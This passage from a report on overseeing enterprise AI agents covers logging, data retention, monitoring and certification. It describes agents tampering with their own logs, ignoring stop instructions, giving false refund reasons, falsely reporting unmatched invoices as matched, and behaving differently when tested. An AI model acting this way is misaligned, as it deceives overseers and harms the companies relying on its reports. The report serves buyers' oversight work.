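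Limits can also weaken without anyone removing them, because newer models may find ways around barriers that held back earlier ones. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the July incident expect that better security controls alone won't prevent others like it. A hospital that tested its limits with last year's model should test them again when the vendor installs a new one.

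Buyers also weaken access limits by connecting agents to more systems. Each connection may be reasonable on its own, but an agent can combine them. Access to supplier contracts is fairly safe if the agent can't send messages, and access to email is fairly safe if the agent has nothing confidential to send. An agent with access to both can leak the contracts. The security team has three pairs of systems to consider for an agent connected to three systems and 45 for one connected to ten, before counting combinations of three or more.

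Organizations are under strong pressure to connect an agent to more systems because each connection makes it more useful. A hospital might let its AI purchasing agent see the surgical schedule to predict how many dressings the wards will need. A year later, the agent may still have that access even if the predictions were no good, because nobody is responsible for removing it. If the permission expired after six months, the department that wanted the predictions would have to show that they were worth the risk before it was renewed.

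## Do logging, data residency and deletion terms help or hinder oversight?

Buyers ask for logs because access limits still leave an agent some freedom, and without a record they can't find out how the agent used it. They also ask the companies that supply the agent to keep as little of the buyer's data as possible, and to store it in a particular country. These demands can conflict, because a conversation that a privacy officer wants deleted may be the only evidence that the agent misbehaved.

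### What a useful log contains

Suppose a bank lets its customer-service agent refund fees of up to $100 without approval. In March the agent refunds $90 to a customer and gives the reason as "duplicate fee". In June an accountant notices that the customer had paid only one fee. The customer says the refund was correct, while the bank and the vendor blame each other. The table shows six things the log should contain and how each would help an investigator.

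| Record | Entry for this refund | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The bank's rules for the agent and the customer's messages | The bank told the agent to refund duplicate fees, and the customer said she had paid twice |
| Permission | Refunds up to $100 | The agent could do this alone |
| Tool calls | Look up fees; refund $90 | The agent checked the account before it paid |
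| Results | One $90 fee; refund accepted | The agent had the correct information |
| Approval | None required | No employee saw the request |
| Model version | The version in use that day | The vendor had installed a new model a week earlier |

The investigator can use this log to rule out several explanations. The lookup worked, so bad data didn't cause the mistake. The customer's messages contain no planted instructions, and no employee approved the refund carelessly. She can also check whether similar refunds became more common after the new model arrived.

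If the log contained only "Refund issued: $90", a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had ignored the account records or never looked at them. For refunds that need approval, the log should also include the approver's name and what the approval screen showed.

### Making the log trustworthy

An agent may tamper with its own records, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, so the payment system should record the refund and send the entry to storage the agent can't reach.

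A hash chain makes later tampering easier to detect. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. Each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes the refund from $90 to $9 in the log, that entry's hash and all the later ones no longer match. An intruder with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the bank should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. A hash chain also can't reveal actions that were never logged, so the bank has to compare the log with its payment records to find them.

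The investigator must also be able to reconstruct the event months later. She can't rely on running the agent again, because a language model may respond differently to the same messages, and the developer may have retired the old version. The customer's account will have changed too, so the log must include a copy of what the agent read in March, rather than a link to the account. If the bank, vendor and developer each hold part of the record, a shared reference number lets her match the parts.

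### Why did the agent issue the refund?

The log is consistent with at least three explanations for the mistake. The agent may have misread the list of fees, given in to an angry customer, or learned that refunds go through when it calls them duplicates. A clearer list could fix the first problem, but the third would give the bank reason to doubt everything else the agent reports.

The model's reasoning might show whether the agent misread the account. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the agent wrote, "There is only one fee, but this reason will be accepted," the bank would know that the agent hadn't misread the account. Such reasoning helped the investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

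However, a model can act for reasons it doesn't write down, or write a plausible justification for something it would have done anyway. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour and aims, often by reading its written reasoning, or chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. The company said it was still investigating the decline, and that the results showed a need for ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

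OpenAI also found that Astra was significantly less likely to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised transactions, in realistic workplace tests. Both findings come from OpenAI's own tests, but together they suggest that a model can behave better while becoming harder to check. A buyer who looks only at the drop in harmful actions could have fewer incidents but understand the remaining ones less well.

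Incriminating reasoning is therefore stronger evidence for the third cause than innocent-looking reasoning is against it. Suppose that the third cause produces 10% of the agent's wrong refunds, and that the agent's reasoning reveals it in 60% of those cases and never raises a false alarm. If an investigator finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning behind a wrong refund, the probability of the third cause falls from 10% to about 4%. If the reasoning revealed it in only 30% of cases, the probability would fall to about 7%.

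When the agent's written reasoning doesn't explain its behavior, experiments can help because they don't depend on that reasoning. The bank could give a test copy of the agent several hundred invented complaints and vary one detail at a time. If the agent often falsely calls a $90 fee a duplicate but rarely does so for a $110 fee, which needs approval, it is probably responding to the approval threshold.

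### What residency and deletion terms promise

Data residency is about where data goes, while zero data retention is about whether the developer keeps it. A developer that stored a German bank's conversations in Frankfurt for 30 days would satisfy a demand for residency but not for zero retention. Processing them in Virginia and deleting them immediately would satisfy only the demand for zero retention.

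Buyers want data residency terms because privacy laws may restrict transfers abroad, and because location affects which authorities can demand the data. DORA also requires European banks' contracts to name the places where suppliers process data. Zero retention reduces the risk that a buyer's secrets leak from the developer or that the developer's staff read them. This matters to a law firm with privileged documents or a bank with unpublished financial results.

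OpenAI's data residency promises are narrower than they sound. Under terms published in November 2026 for its API (the connection through which other companies' software uses its models), customers can have data stored and processed in the United States or Europe. For Canada, Japan, Britain and several other countries, OpenAI promises only local storage and may process the data elsewhere. Residency doesn't cover account information or usage statistics, and it adds 10% to the price of newer models.

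Zero retention has exceptions that matter especially for agents. OpenAI doesn't offer it for its agents interface, which stores data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also excludes the company's managed agents from zero retention, except those whose records customers store themselves. Customers with zero retention can still use excluded features, so a vendor could do so by mistake and leave a bank's conversations in storage. Anything an agent sends to an outside tool is subject to that tool's terms.

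A buyer that requires zero retention can also lose records it needs for oversight. Anthropic's compliance service gives companies access to records of how their staff use Claude, including transcripts of sessions on employees' computers. It keeps those transcripts for six years by default, but doesn't capture local sessions under zero retention. A bank that asks for both audit logs and zero retention should therefore keep its own copy. Anthropic is testing a feature that would allow this by sending records of an agent's steps to a service the customer chooses.

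### Why developers want to keep conversations

Developers look for misuse partly by examining stored conversations, because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each version independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A safety system can't detect this pattern if it doesn't retain the earlier requests.

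Attackers can also divide their work into pieces that look innocent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Someone who saw only one session could easily have missed the larger plan.

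The same is true of an agent that misbehaves without an attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. Its next action might look routine, and only the earlier instruction shows that it is disobeying. Stored conversations therefore help detect alignment failures as well as crime, though developers write much more about crime.

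The evidence that the most capable models need special treatment is less direct. Anthropic (2026) published misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of which is subject to its mandatory retention rule. The cases show that serious misuse happens and that Anthropic can find some of it. Anthropic argues that the rule is needed because similar misuse of a stronger model could do more harm. That is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how much the rule helps.

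### Who keeps what

In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day data retention for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, even for customers who previously had zero retention. But OpenAI continued to offer eligible customers zero retention for its most advanced models. The table summarises the terms in late November 2026, using OpenAI's documentation, *API and data retention*, and Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

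| Service | What the provider keeps | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Logs that may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Customers that OpenAI approves, but it can exclude particular models for particular customers after written notice |
| Fable and Mythos | Prompts and responses, for at least 30 days | Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero retention for internal applications |
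| Other Claude models | No prompts or responses by default, though some features store them | Eligible customers can request a zero-retention arrangement |

Anthropic and OpenAI can still store some data from customers with zero retention. Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them.

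Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also applies to Fable and Mythos when a buyer uses them through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Google's Gemini models are a separate product, so a buyer can't assume Google handles Gemini data the same way.

Thirty days is also too short for some investigations. The accountant in our example questioned the March refund in June, when a 30-day copy would have been deleted. In the Hugging Face incident, about seven weeks passed between the first sighting of agents leaving messages and the shutdown, so a 30-day record would have lost the earliest signs by then. The developer's copy can help catch an attack in progress, but the bank needs its own log for disputes.

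### Can a developer monitor conversations without holding them?

Anthropic expected its rule to be unpopular and warned that it could "pose real risks to our business success" (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Customers objected, and both companies have since developed ways to monitor conversations that their own staff can't read.

The simplest alternative is to check each request as it arrives and then discard it. OpenAI already does this for customers with zero retention. These checks can stop an obvious attack immediately, unlike a later review of stored data. But they evaluate each interaction separately, so they can miss an attacker who tries 300 versions of a request.

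A developer could instead keep only the conversations that its automated checks flag. OpenAI reserves the right to do this for particular customers and models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may read what it keeps. This protects the privacy of most conversations. But if an attack consists of 20 innocent-looking requests in separate conversations and the checks flag only the last, the developer won't have the other 19 requests it needs to understand the attack.

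Storage under the customer's control avoids this problem. Anthropic released an early version of such a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 23 November 2026. It works roughly as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account for 30 days and holds the encryption keys.
2. Automated software occasionally scans the stored conversations for patterns of serious misuse.
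3. If it finds one, it sends the customer an alert.
4. The customer's staff read the conversations and decide what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert, but can't see the conversations.

The cloud company, rather than Anthropic, runs the checks on Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped develop the system, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Many customers wanted their own employees to review alerts, because strict rules govern who may see confidential information.

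OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also examines related interactions together. Customers can keep the data, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem unless the customer chooses to share more. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts from the company while its models process them.

These systems look like a good compromise because they preserve most of the evidence without giving the developer's staff access to it. Anthropic's system had been in public beta for only a few days by late November, so there is little evidence yet of how many attacks it catches. It also has three weaknesses that better software may not fix.

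First, the customer may not investigate. A bank will want to know about stolen credentials, but it has less reason to investigate an agent that broke a rule in the bank's favour, for example by obtaining confidential information about a competitor. Anthropic would know that an alert occurred, but couldn't easily distinguish a false alarm from a real one that the bank ignored.

Second, the scans look for serious harm, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Help Net Security reports that they can also detect agents that break into systems without their users' approval. A mistaken $90 refund is unlikely to trigger an alert, even if the agent gave a false reason for it, so the bank has to find such cases itself.

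Third, the developer learns less from failures. If Anthropic can't read the conversation in which an agent exceeded its authority, it has less evidence to help it prevent the same behaviour in the next model. Banks could help by agreeing in their contracts to share such conversations after removing their customers' details. The bank would bear the cost while all the developer's other customers shared the benefit, so developers may have to offer something in return.

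A developer's strict retention rule could reduce monitoring overall if it drives away the customers with the most sensitive work. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are turning to open models, which they can run on their own computers. The developer of such a model may see none of the conversations.

### What residency contributes

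Data residency has very little effect on alignment, because a model that invents duplicate fees will do so wherever it is hosted. Residency could affect an agent's behaviour indirectly if the buyer's preferred region offered only an older model. For instance, OpenAI found Astra significantly more robust to planted instructions than its predecessor, so a buyer limited to the older model would have an agent that is easier to trick.

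Data residency does more for privacy and legal control than for oversight. It can help a bank comply with local law and make it clearer which authorities can demand the data. But the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, can oblige American companies to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad.

Data residency can also limit the developer's monitoring. For most regions outside the United States, OpenAI offers it only to customers who also have zero retention or a similar arrangement that keeps their conversations out of its monitoring logs. A Canadian bank that only wanted its data stored in Canada would therefore also keep any evidence of misuse out of those logs.

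If that bank chose zero retention, the promise of Canadian storage would cover little, because OpenAI would keep almost none of the bank's conversations and could still process them in another country. The location of the bank's own audit log matters more, because its supervisor is likely to request that log after an incident.

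## What does a security certificate prove about an agent's behaviour?

Buyers can't check most of a vendor's promises about access, logs and deletion without inspecting the vendor. A vendor with 500 customers can't host 500 inspections, so it pays one outside auditor and shows every customer the result. This works fairly well for questions such as whether former employees can still log in, but buyers learn much less from it about what an agent does with its access.

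### What the auditors examine

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The vendor describes its system and its controls, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose a vendor promises to close employees' accounts within a day of when they leave. For Type I, the auditor checks that the vendor has a suitable procedure. For Type II, the auditor might also pick 25 former employees and check whether the vendor closed each account on time.

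ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it manages AI. The AI standard requires a company to have an AI policy, assess how its systems could affect people, monitor those systems and correct problems. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that issue AI management certificates because, according to ISO, auditors need specialised knowledge to judge AI risks.

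HITRUST's AI security certification comes closest to examining a product. It builds on one of HITRUST's general security assessments, adding requirements for a particular AI system, such as defences against prompt injection.

| Assessment | What it covers | Who carries it out | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of the vendor's controls on one date | An accounting firm | Often once, before a first Type II report |
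| SOC 2 Type II | Design and operation of the controls over a period | An accounting firm | Usually every year |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | A certification body | A full audit every three years, with smaller ones each year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI | A certification body | The same three-year cycle |
| HITRUST's AI certification | Security controls around an AI system | An outside assessor, whose work HITRUST reviews | Every one or two years, depending on the general assessment |

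Security certificates are mainly based on audits of controls, in which an auditor checks whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. The auditor can do this without observing how an agent behaves. Testing an agent's behaviour requires giving it a task and comparing what it did with what it should have done.

A security audit can overlap with testing of an agent's behaviour. If a vendor's procedure is to run 1,000 test conversations before each release, an auditor may ask for proof that it ran them. But the auditor will probably check that the tests took place and that somebody approved the results, not whether the tests were hard enough.

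### An agent that could pass all four

Suppose a company uses an agent to match suppliers' invoices with delivery records before it pays them. The agent is given 400 invoices and can't find delivery records for 20 of them. It marks all 400 as matched and reports that the job is complete, perhaps because its training rewarded finished tasks. The company then pays for 20 deliveries that may never have arrived.

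The vendor could still get a clean SOC 2 report. The agent used its own account, opened only the systems it was allowed to open, and left an intact log showing that it had marked 400 invoices as matched. The vendor can choose to include a SOC 2 category called processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete and accurate, but the auditor then tests the vendor's own control. If that control counts the invoices with the status "matched", it will report that all 400 were processed correctly.

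The agent wouldn't endanger the vendor's ISO 27001 certificate either, since no data leaked and nobody changed records without permission. The HITRUST certification mostly covers attacks, and nobody attacked the agent.

ISO/IEC 42001 offers the best chance of catching the problem because it requires the vendor to monitor its AI. If staff compared a random 30 of the 400 matches with the delivery records, they would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one false match. But the standard leaves the choice of monitoring largely to the vendor. A vendor that tracked response times and customer complaints might satisfy its auditor and never find the false matches.

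### Many certificates, few published tests

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They read documentation and tried demos, but did not test the agents. They also invited the developers to correct mistakes, though only four sent substantive comments.

Five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and four of those five came from Chinese companies. Of the 25 agents from non-Chinese companies, 24 had at least one, so a buyer choosing among those 25 can't learn much from a vendor's certificate.

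Far fewer developers published evidence about behaviour. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had their own system card, a developer's report on a product's capabilities and safety tests. A card for the underlying model is less useful to a buyer because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions.

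The researchers recorded eight types of safety information for each agent, including guardrails, risk evaluations and outside testing. They found no information for 66% of the entries on enterprise agents and 44% of those on chat agents. The difference is surprising because enterprise buyers, unlike ordinary chatbot users, send vendors long questionnaires. One reason is that the companies behind the leading chatbots also train the models and publish reports on them. Vendors of enterprise agents tend to treat safety as compliance and data security.

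HubSpot's Breeze agents are an example. HubSpot lists SOC 2 among its certifications and says the company PacketLabs tried to break into the product, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. HubSpot's customers choose many of the agents' settings, including whether an action needs approval, so they take on much of the responsibility for the agents' behaviour but cannot inspect the model.

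A vendor may have tested an agent thoroughly without publishing the results. It may also show them to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, which is common in enterprise sales. One of the eight entries is for known incidents, and a blank there could mean that there are none. The index measures what a buyer can find out before contacting the vendor, rather than how safe the agents are.

### What vendors write when a buyer asks

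*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors disclose when buyers ask. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a standard form with 23 open-ended questions for sellers of AI systems. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who sell or buy such systems.

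Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the highest score for describing the intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest score for training data and evaluation. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance, such as accuracy. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Others answered the performance question by saying how much time their product saved.

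Some of the vendors' reasons are understandable. Many saw the form as an advertisement because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. They also feared that competitors would obtain anything they wrote to a government agency. Some didn't have the answers because they had built their products on another company's model.

Agencies that couldn't judge quality from the forms often relied on SOC 2 and ISO certificates instead. This is reasonable for checking whether a vendor looks after data, but certificates can't replace the missing information about performance and training.

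These buyers were local governments, and the forms covered AI systems in general, not just agents. A large bank can sign a confidentiality agreement and threaten to buy elsewhere, so it should get better answers than a small city does on a public form. But some of the agencies' staff had little interest in technical detail, and a vendor has no reason to volunteer test results to a buyer who won't read them.

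### When the worst vendors want the certificate most

A certificate could be worse than uninformative if it attracts the vendors with the worst agents. A vendor whose agent does badly in pilots has a strong reason to seek a certificate that persuades buyers to skip the pilot. This is a form of adverse selection, in which sellers know more about their quality than buyers do and the worst sellers have the most to gain from an offer.

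The worry comes from a study of websites by the economist Benjamin Edelman. In the 2000s, many sites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman compared the seals with data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal from BBBOnline, a rival scheme with stricter requirements, was a mildly good sign.

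An invented example shows why strictness matters so much. Suppose that 20% of vendors sell an agent that misreports its work.

| Certification scheme | Vendors of honest agents that are certified | Vendors of misreporting agents that are certified | Chance that a certified agent misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every vendor has it | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Easy to get, and most attractive to weak vendors | 60% | 90% | 27% |
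| Tests agents' reports against the facts | 90% | 30% | 8% |

A buyer who knows nothing else about an agent would estimate a 20% chance that it misreports. The first scheme leaves that estimate unchanged, the second raises it, and only the third lowers it, which gives the buyer a reason to trust the agent more.

SOC 2 is probably closer to the first scheme than the second. It costs much more than a website seal and involves an audit, and large customers demand it from good and bad vendors alike. Edelman's result is a warning about lax certification, not evidence about today's AI vendors.

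Delve, a startup that raised $32 million, sells software to help companies pass SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026, a group of anonymous former customers accused it of inventing evidence and sending clients to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, claims that the company wrote auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the group examined 494 SOC 2 reports and, according to the group, 493 were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors.

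Delve denied the accusations. It said that it provides software and templates, and that independent auditors write the reports and reach their own conclusions.

Similar wording is weak evidence by itself, because honest SOC 2 reports also contain a lot of standard text. Conclusions written before the audit would be much more serious. Even if all the accusations are true, they concern one company and the auditors it worked with, so they don't show that most SOC 2 reports are worthless. But they show how hard it is for a buyer to tell a careful audit from a careless one when both produce similar documents. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face legal consequences.

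### A certificate that requires tests

A standard could avoid many of these problems by requiring someone to test the agent itself. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, has this requirement. The startup's founders include a former Anthropic employee and a former chief operating officer of METR, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025).

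AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An accredited auditor reviews the vendor's code, settings and logs, while AIUC tests the agent with thousands of prompts designed to make it fail. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that carries out these audits, describes the process. The vendor has a full audit every year and technical tests every quarter.

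AIUC requires outside experts to test, at least every three months, whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, opens restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended scope, according to the copy of the requirement in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*. SOC 2 and the two ISO standards have no comparable requirement. AIUC's tests also cover hallucinations, so they are more likely to catch the invoice agent. The testers would still need to include invoices without delivery records, and to check the records rather than the agent's report.

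Testing every quarter matters because vendors change their models. If a vendor installs a new model at a random time, the next quarterly test is six weeks away on average, compared with six months for an annual audit. A buyer that wants a test before the new model goes live still has to require it in the contract.

The number of tests also limits what they can show. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, announced that AIUC-1's testers had put its products through more than 2,000 scenarios. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below 3/*n*. For 2,000 tests that is 0.15%, so an agent that processes 100,000 invoices a year could still mishandle up to 150 of them. UiPath's scenarios also covered several products, so each product may have faced far fewer than 2,000.

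This calculation holds only if the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. A model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) might report missing records honestly in the test and hide them later, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute study evaluation awareness in advanced models, but a vendor's finished agent may behave differently from the model they tested.

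Some requirements are much easier to satisfy than the one on unauthorised actions. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls under which a vendor must "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, cautions in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society. A buyer who assumes that every control involved a test would overestimate what the certificate proves.

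The vendor also chooses which agent to certify. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor can largely choose which tools and data the audit covers. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. That is good practice, but a vendor could instead certify a harmless agent that looks up delivery dates and display the certification logo next to an uncertified agent that pays invoices.

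### Who is certified and who profits

Besides UiPath, the certified companies include ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and BlackLine, which sells finance software. BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). UiPath was the first "enterprise automation platform", and Fieldguide (2026) was the first AI platform for "audit and advisory". Companies announcing such narrow firsts presumably expect the certificate to help them sell. In this report's terms, the certificate is probably priced, but the good behaviour it is supposed to indicate is priced only if badly behaved agents tend to fail the tests.

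AIUC has an unusual number of roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents that pass. The vendor picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too generous. Unlike AIUC's auditors, the organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 are accredited by independent bodies.

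Several other supporters of AIUC-1 have something to gain. UiPath helped shape the standard before meeting it. Fieldguide sells software that auditors can use for AIUC-1 audits. Accounting firms earn fees from the audits, and their professional body, the AICPA, partnered with AIUC in October 2026 (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The AICPA's new assurance offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

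Nearly all the praise for AIUC-1 comes from companies that sell it, audit against it or hold its certificate, so buyers should give that praise little weight. These ties don't show that the tests are lax. The people who know most about a subject often help write its standards, and the AICPA's involvement may lead to stricter rules for auditors.

### Can insurance keep the certifier honest?

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused expensive accidents. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that agents that pass the audit could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do.

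Suppose a careless vendor's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, while a careful vendor's agent has a 1% chance. Their expected annual losses are $100,000 and $50,000. If the insurer can tell the agents apart, the careful vendor pays roughly $50,000 a year less than the careless one, which could pay for some of the work that made its agent safer. If the insurer can't tell them apart and insures equal numbers of both, it has to charge each about $75,000. Careful vendors may then decide that the insurance isn't worth the price, leaving the insurer with the careless ones. To avoid this adverse selection, the insurer needs good tests too.

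How much AIUC would lose from a bad certificate depends on who pays the claims. The company advertises cover for losses of up to $50 million, backed by "the world's most trusted insurers", according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. If those insurers pay the claims, they bear most of the direct loss. AIUC would still suffer if they withdrew, but that gives it a weaker incentive to certify carefully than paying the claims would.

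Several American legislative proposals would have private organisations certify the developers of the most advanced models, with developers typically choosing and paying their certifiers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk also has money at stake.

However, insurers have little experience of these risks. Several large ones, including American International Group, have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims about AI, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. This could make specialised policies such as AIUC's more attractive, because a vendor's ordinary insurance may no longer cover its agent. The requests also suggest that experienced insurers don't trust their own estimates. Insurers usually depend on accidents being spread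 out, but nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a fault in one model could lead to claims from many vendors at once.

Insurance also covers only losses that somebody notices and claims. If the company never finds out about the 20 false matches, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to raise the vendor's premium. And an agent that oversteps its permissions harmlessly costs the insurer no more than one that stays within them.

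### Do certified agents fail less often?

There appears to be no published evidence that certified agents behave better than uncertified ones. AIUC-1's tests seem likely to catch some bad agents, and a vendor that fixes the problems they reveal should have a better product. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of incidents or insurance claims between the two groups.

Such a comparison would be difficult. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones caused a serious loss each year, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 agents of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for which vendors seek certification. Careful vendors may be more likely to apply, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. Vendors of risky agents may also be more likely to apply, because their customers worry more,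 and that would make it look less effective.

Researchers could learn more quickly by giving certified and uncertified agents the same tasks and counting how often each group oversteps or misreports. The tasks should be new to both AIUC and the vendors. AIUC could help by publishing how many tests each agent failed at first and in later quarters, and eventually how many claims its insurers paid.

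Until then, a buyer can learn more by reading the report behind the certificate. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. The company with the invoice agent could also run its own test during the pilot by removing 20 delivery records, giving the agent 400 invoices and checking how many the agent reports as matched.

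## Do buyers' demands change what AI developers build?

A company can remove 20 delivery records before a pilot to test whether its invoice agent reports honestly. Vendors who expect this test, and expect to lose the sale if the agent fails, have a reason to fix the agent first. Whether the fix is worth paying for depends on how much revenue is at stake and how easily the vendor could keep that revenue without it.

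### When real compliance pays

Let *R* be the revenue from customers who make some feature a condition of purchase. A vendor that builds the feature keeps this revenue with probability *p*. A vendor that only claims to have it keeps the revenue with probability *q*, so *q* is now the chance of getting away with the claim rather than the chance of discovery. Building the feature costs *C* more than claiming it. The vendor expects *R* × *p* − *C* from building and *R* × *q* from claiming, so building pays when

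*R* × (*p* − *q*) > *C*

Single sign-on lets employees log in to a product with their company account, and a buyer's IT staff can test it in ten minutes. Accurate self-reporting, meaning that the agent's account of its work matches what it did, is much harder to check. The table compares the two using invented figures.

| | Single sign-on | Self-reporting, untested | Self-reporting, tested in a pilot |
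|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at stake (*R*) | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chance of keeping it with the real feature (*p*) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of keeping it with only a claim (*q*) | 10% | 87% | 50% |
| Gain from the real feature, *R* × (*p* − *q*) | $1.6 million | $60,000 | $800,000 |
| Extra cost (*C*) | $150,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Does building it pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

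The customers in the last two columns want accurate reports equally and would pay the same for them, but the vendor's investment is worthwhile only with the test. Without it, the vendor would need more than $20 million of revenue at stake to justify the investment.

If buyers can't tell a real feature from a merely claimed one at all, *p* equals *q* and the gain from building the real one is zero, however large *R* is. This is true even if every buyer requires the feature.

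Honesty can cost a vendor money. Suppose one vendor measures its agent and discloses that 2% of the agent's reports are wrong, while a competitor that has never measured its own agent writes "fully accurate". If the disclosure lowers the first vendor's chance of keeping the business to 80%, that vendor expects $140,000 less than if it had made the same unsupported claim, before counting the cost of measuring.

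Few buyers seem to check vendors' claims enough to create a large gap between *p* and *q*. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) describes an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East. Only 21% said they continuously monitor the risks of other companies' AI, and 13% said they use independent assurance. If 13% of the customers in our example checked independently and caught half of the false claims, real self-reporting would gain the vendor about $120,000, far less than it costs. The actual gap could be larger, because customers also discover false claims by accident.

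The formula leaves out lawsuits and the vendor's own standards. Some vendors will fix a dishonest agent because they don't want to sell one, but buyers can't count on that and can't easily tell which vendors would.

### How a demand reaches the developer

Suppose a bank buys a customer-service agent from a vendor, and the agent runs on another developer's model. The bank complains that the agent's reports are unreliable. The vendor can respond without involving the developer, for example by generating the reports from payment records instead of having the model write them. This works well for refunds, but payment records can't confirm a claim such as "I explained the overdraft terms to the customer".

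If the bank leaves, the developer loses at most $200,000, and nothing if the bank's next vendor uses the same model. That is quite likely, since nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index rely on one of three model families. If the next vendor were equally likely to use any of the three, the developer's expected loss would be about $133,000. The developer might also never learn why the bank left.

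Cloud companies can act as intermediaries between buyers and AI developers. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through its cloud providers, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public.

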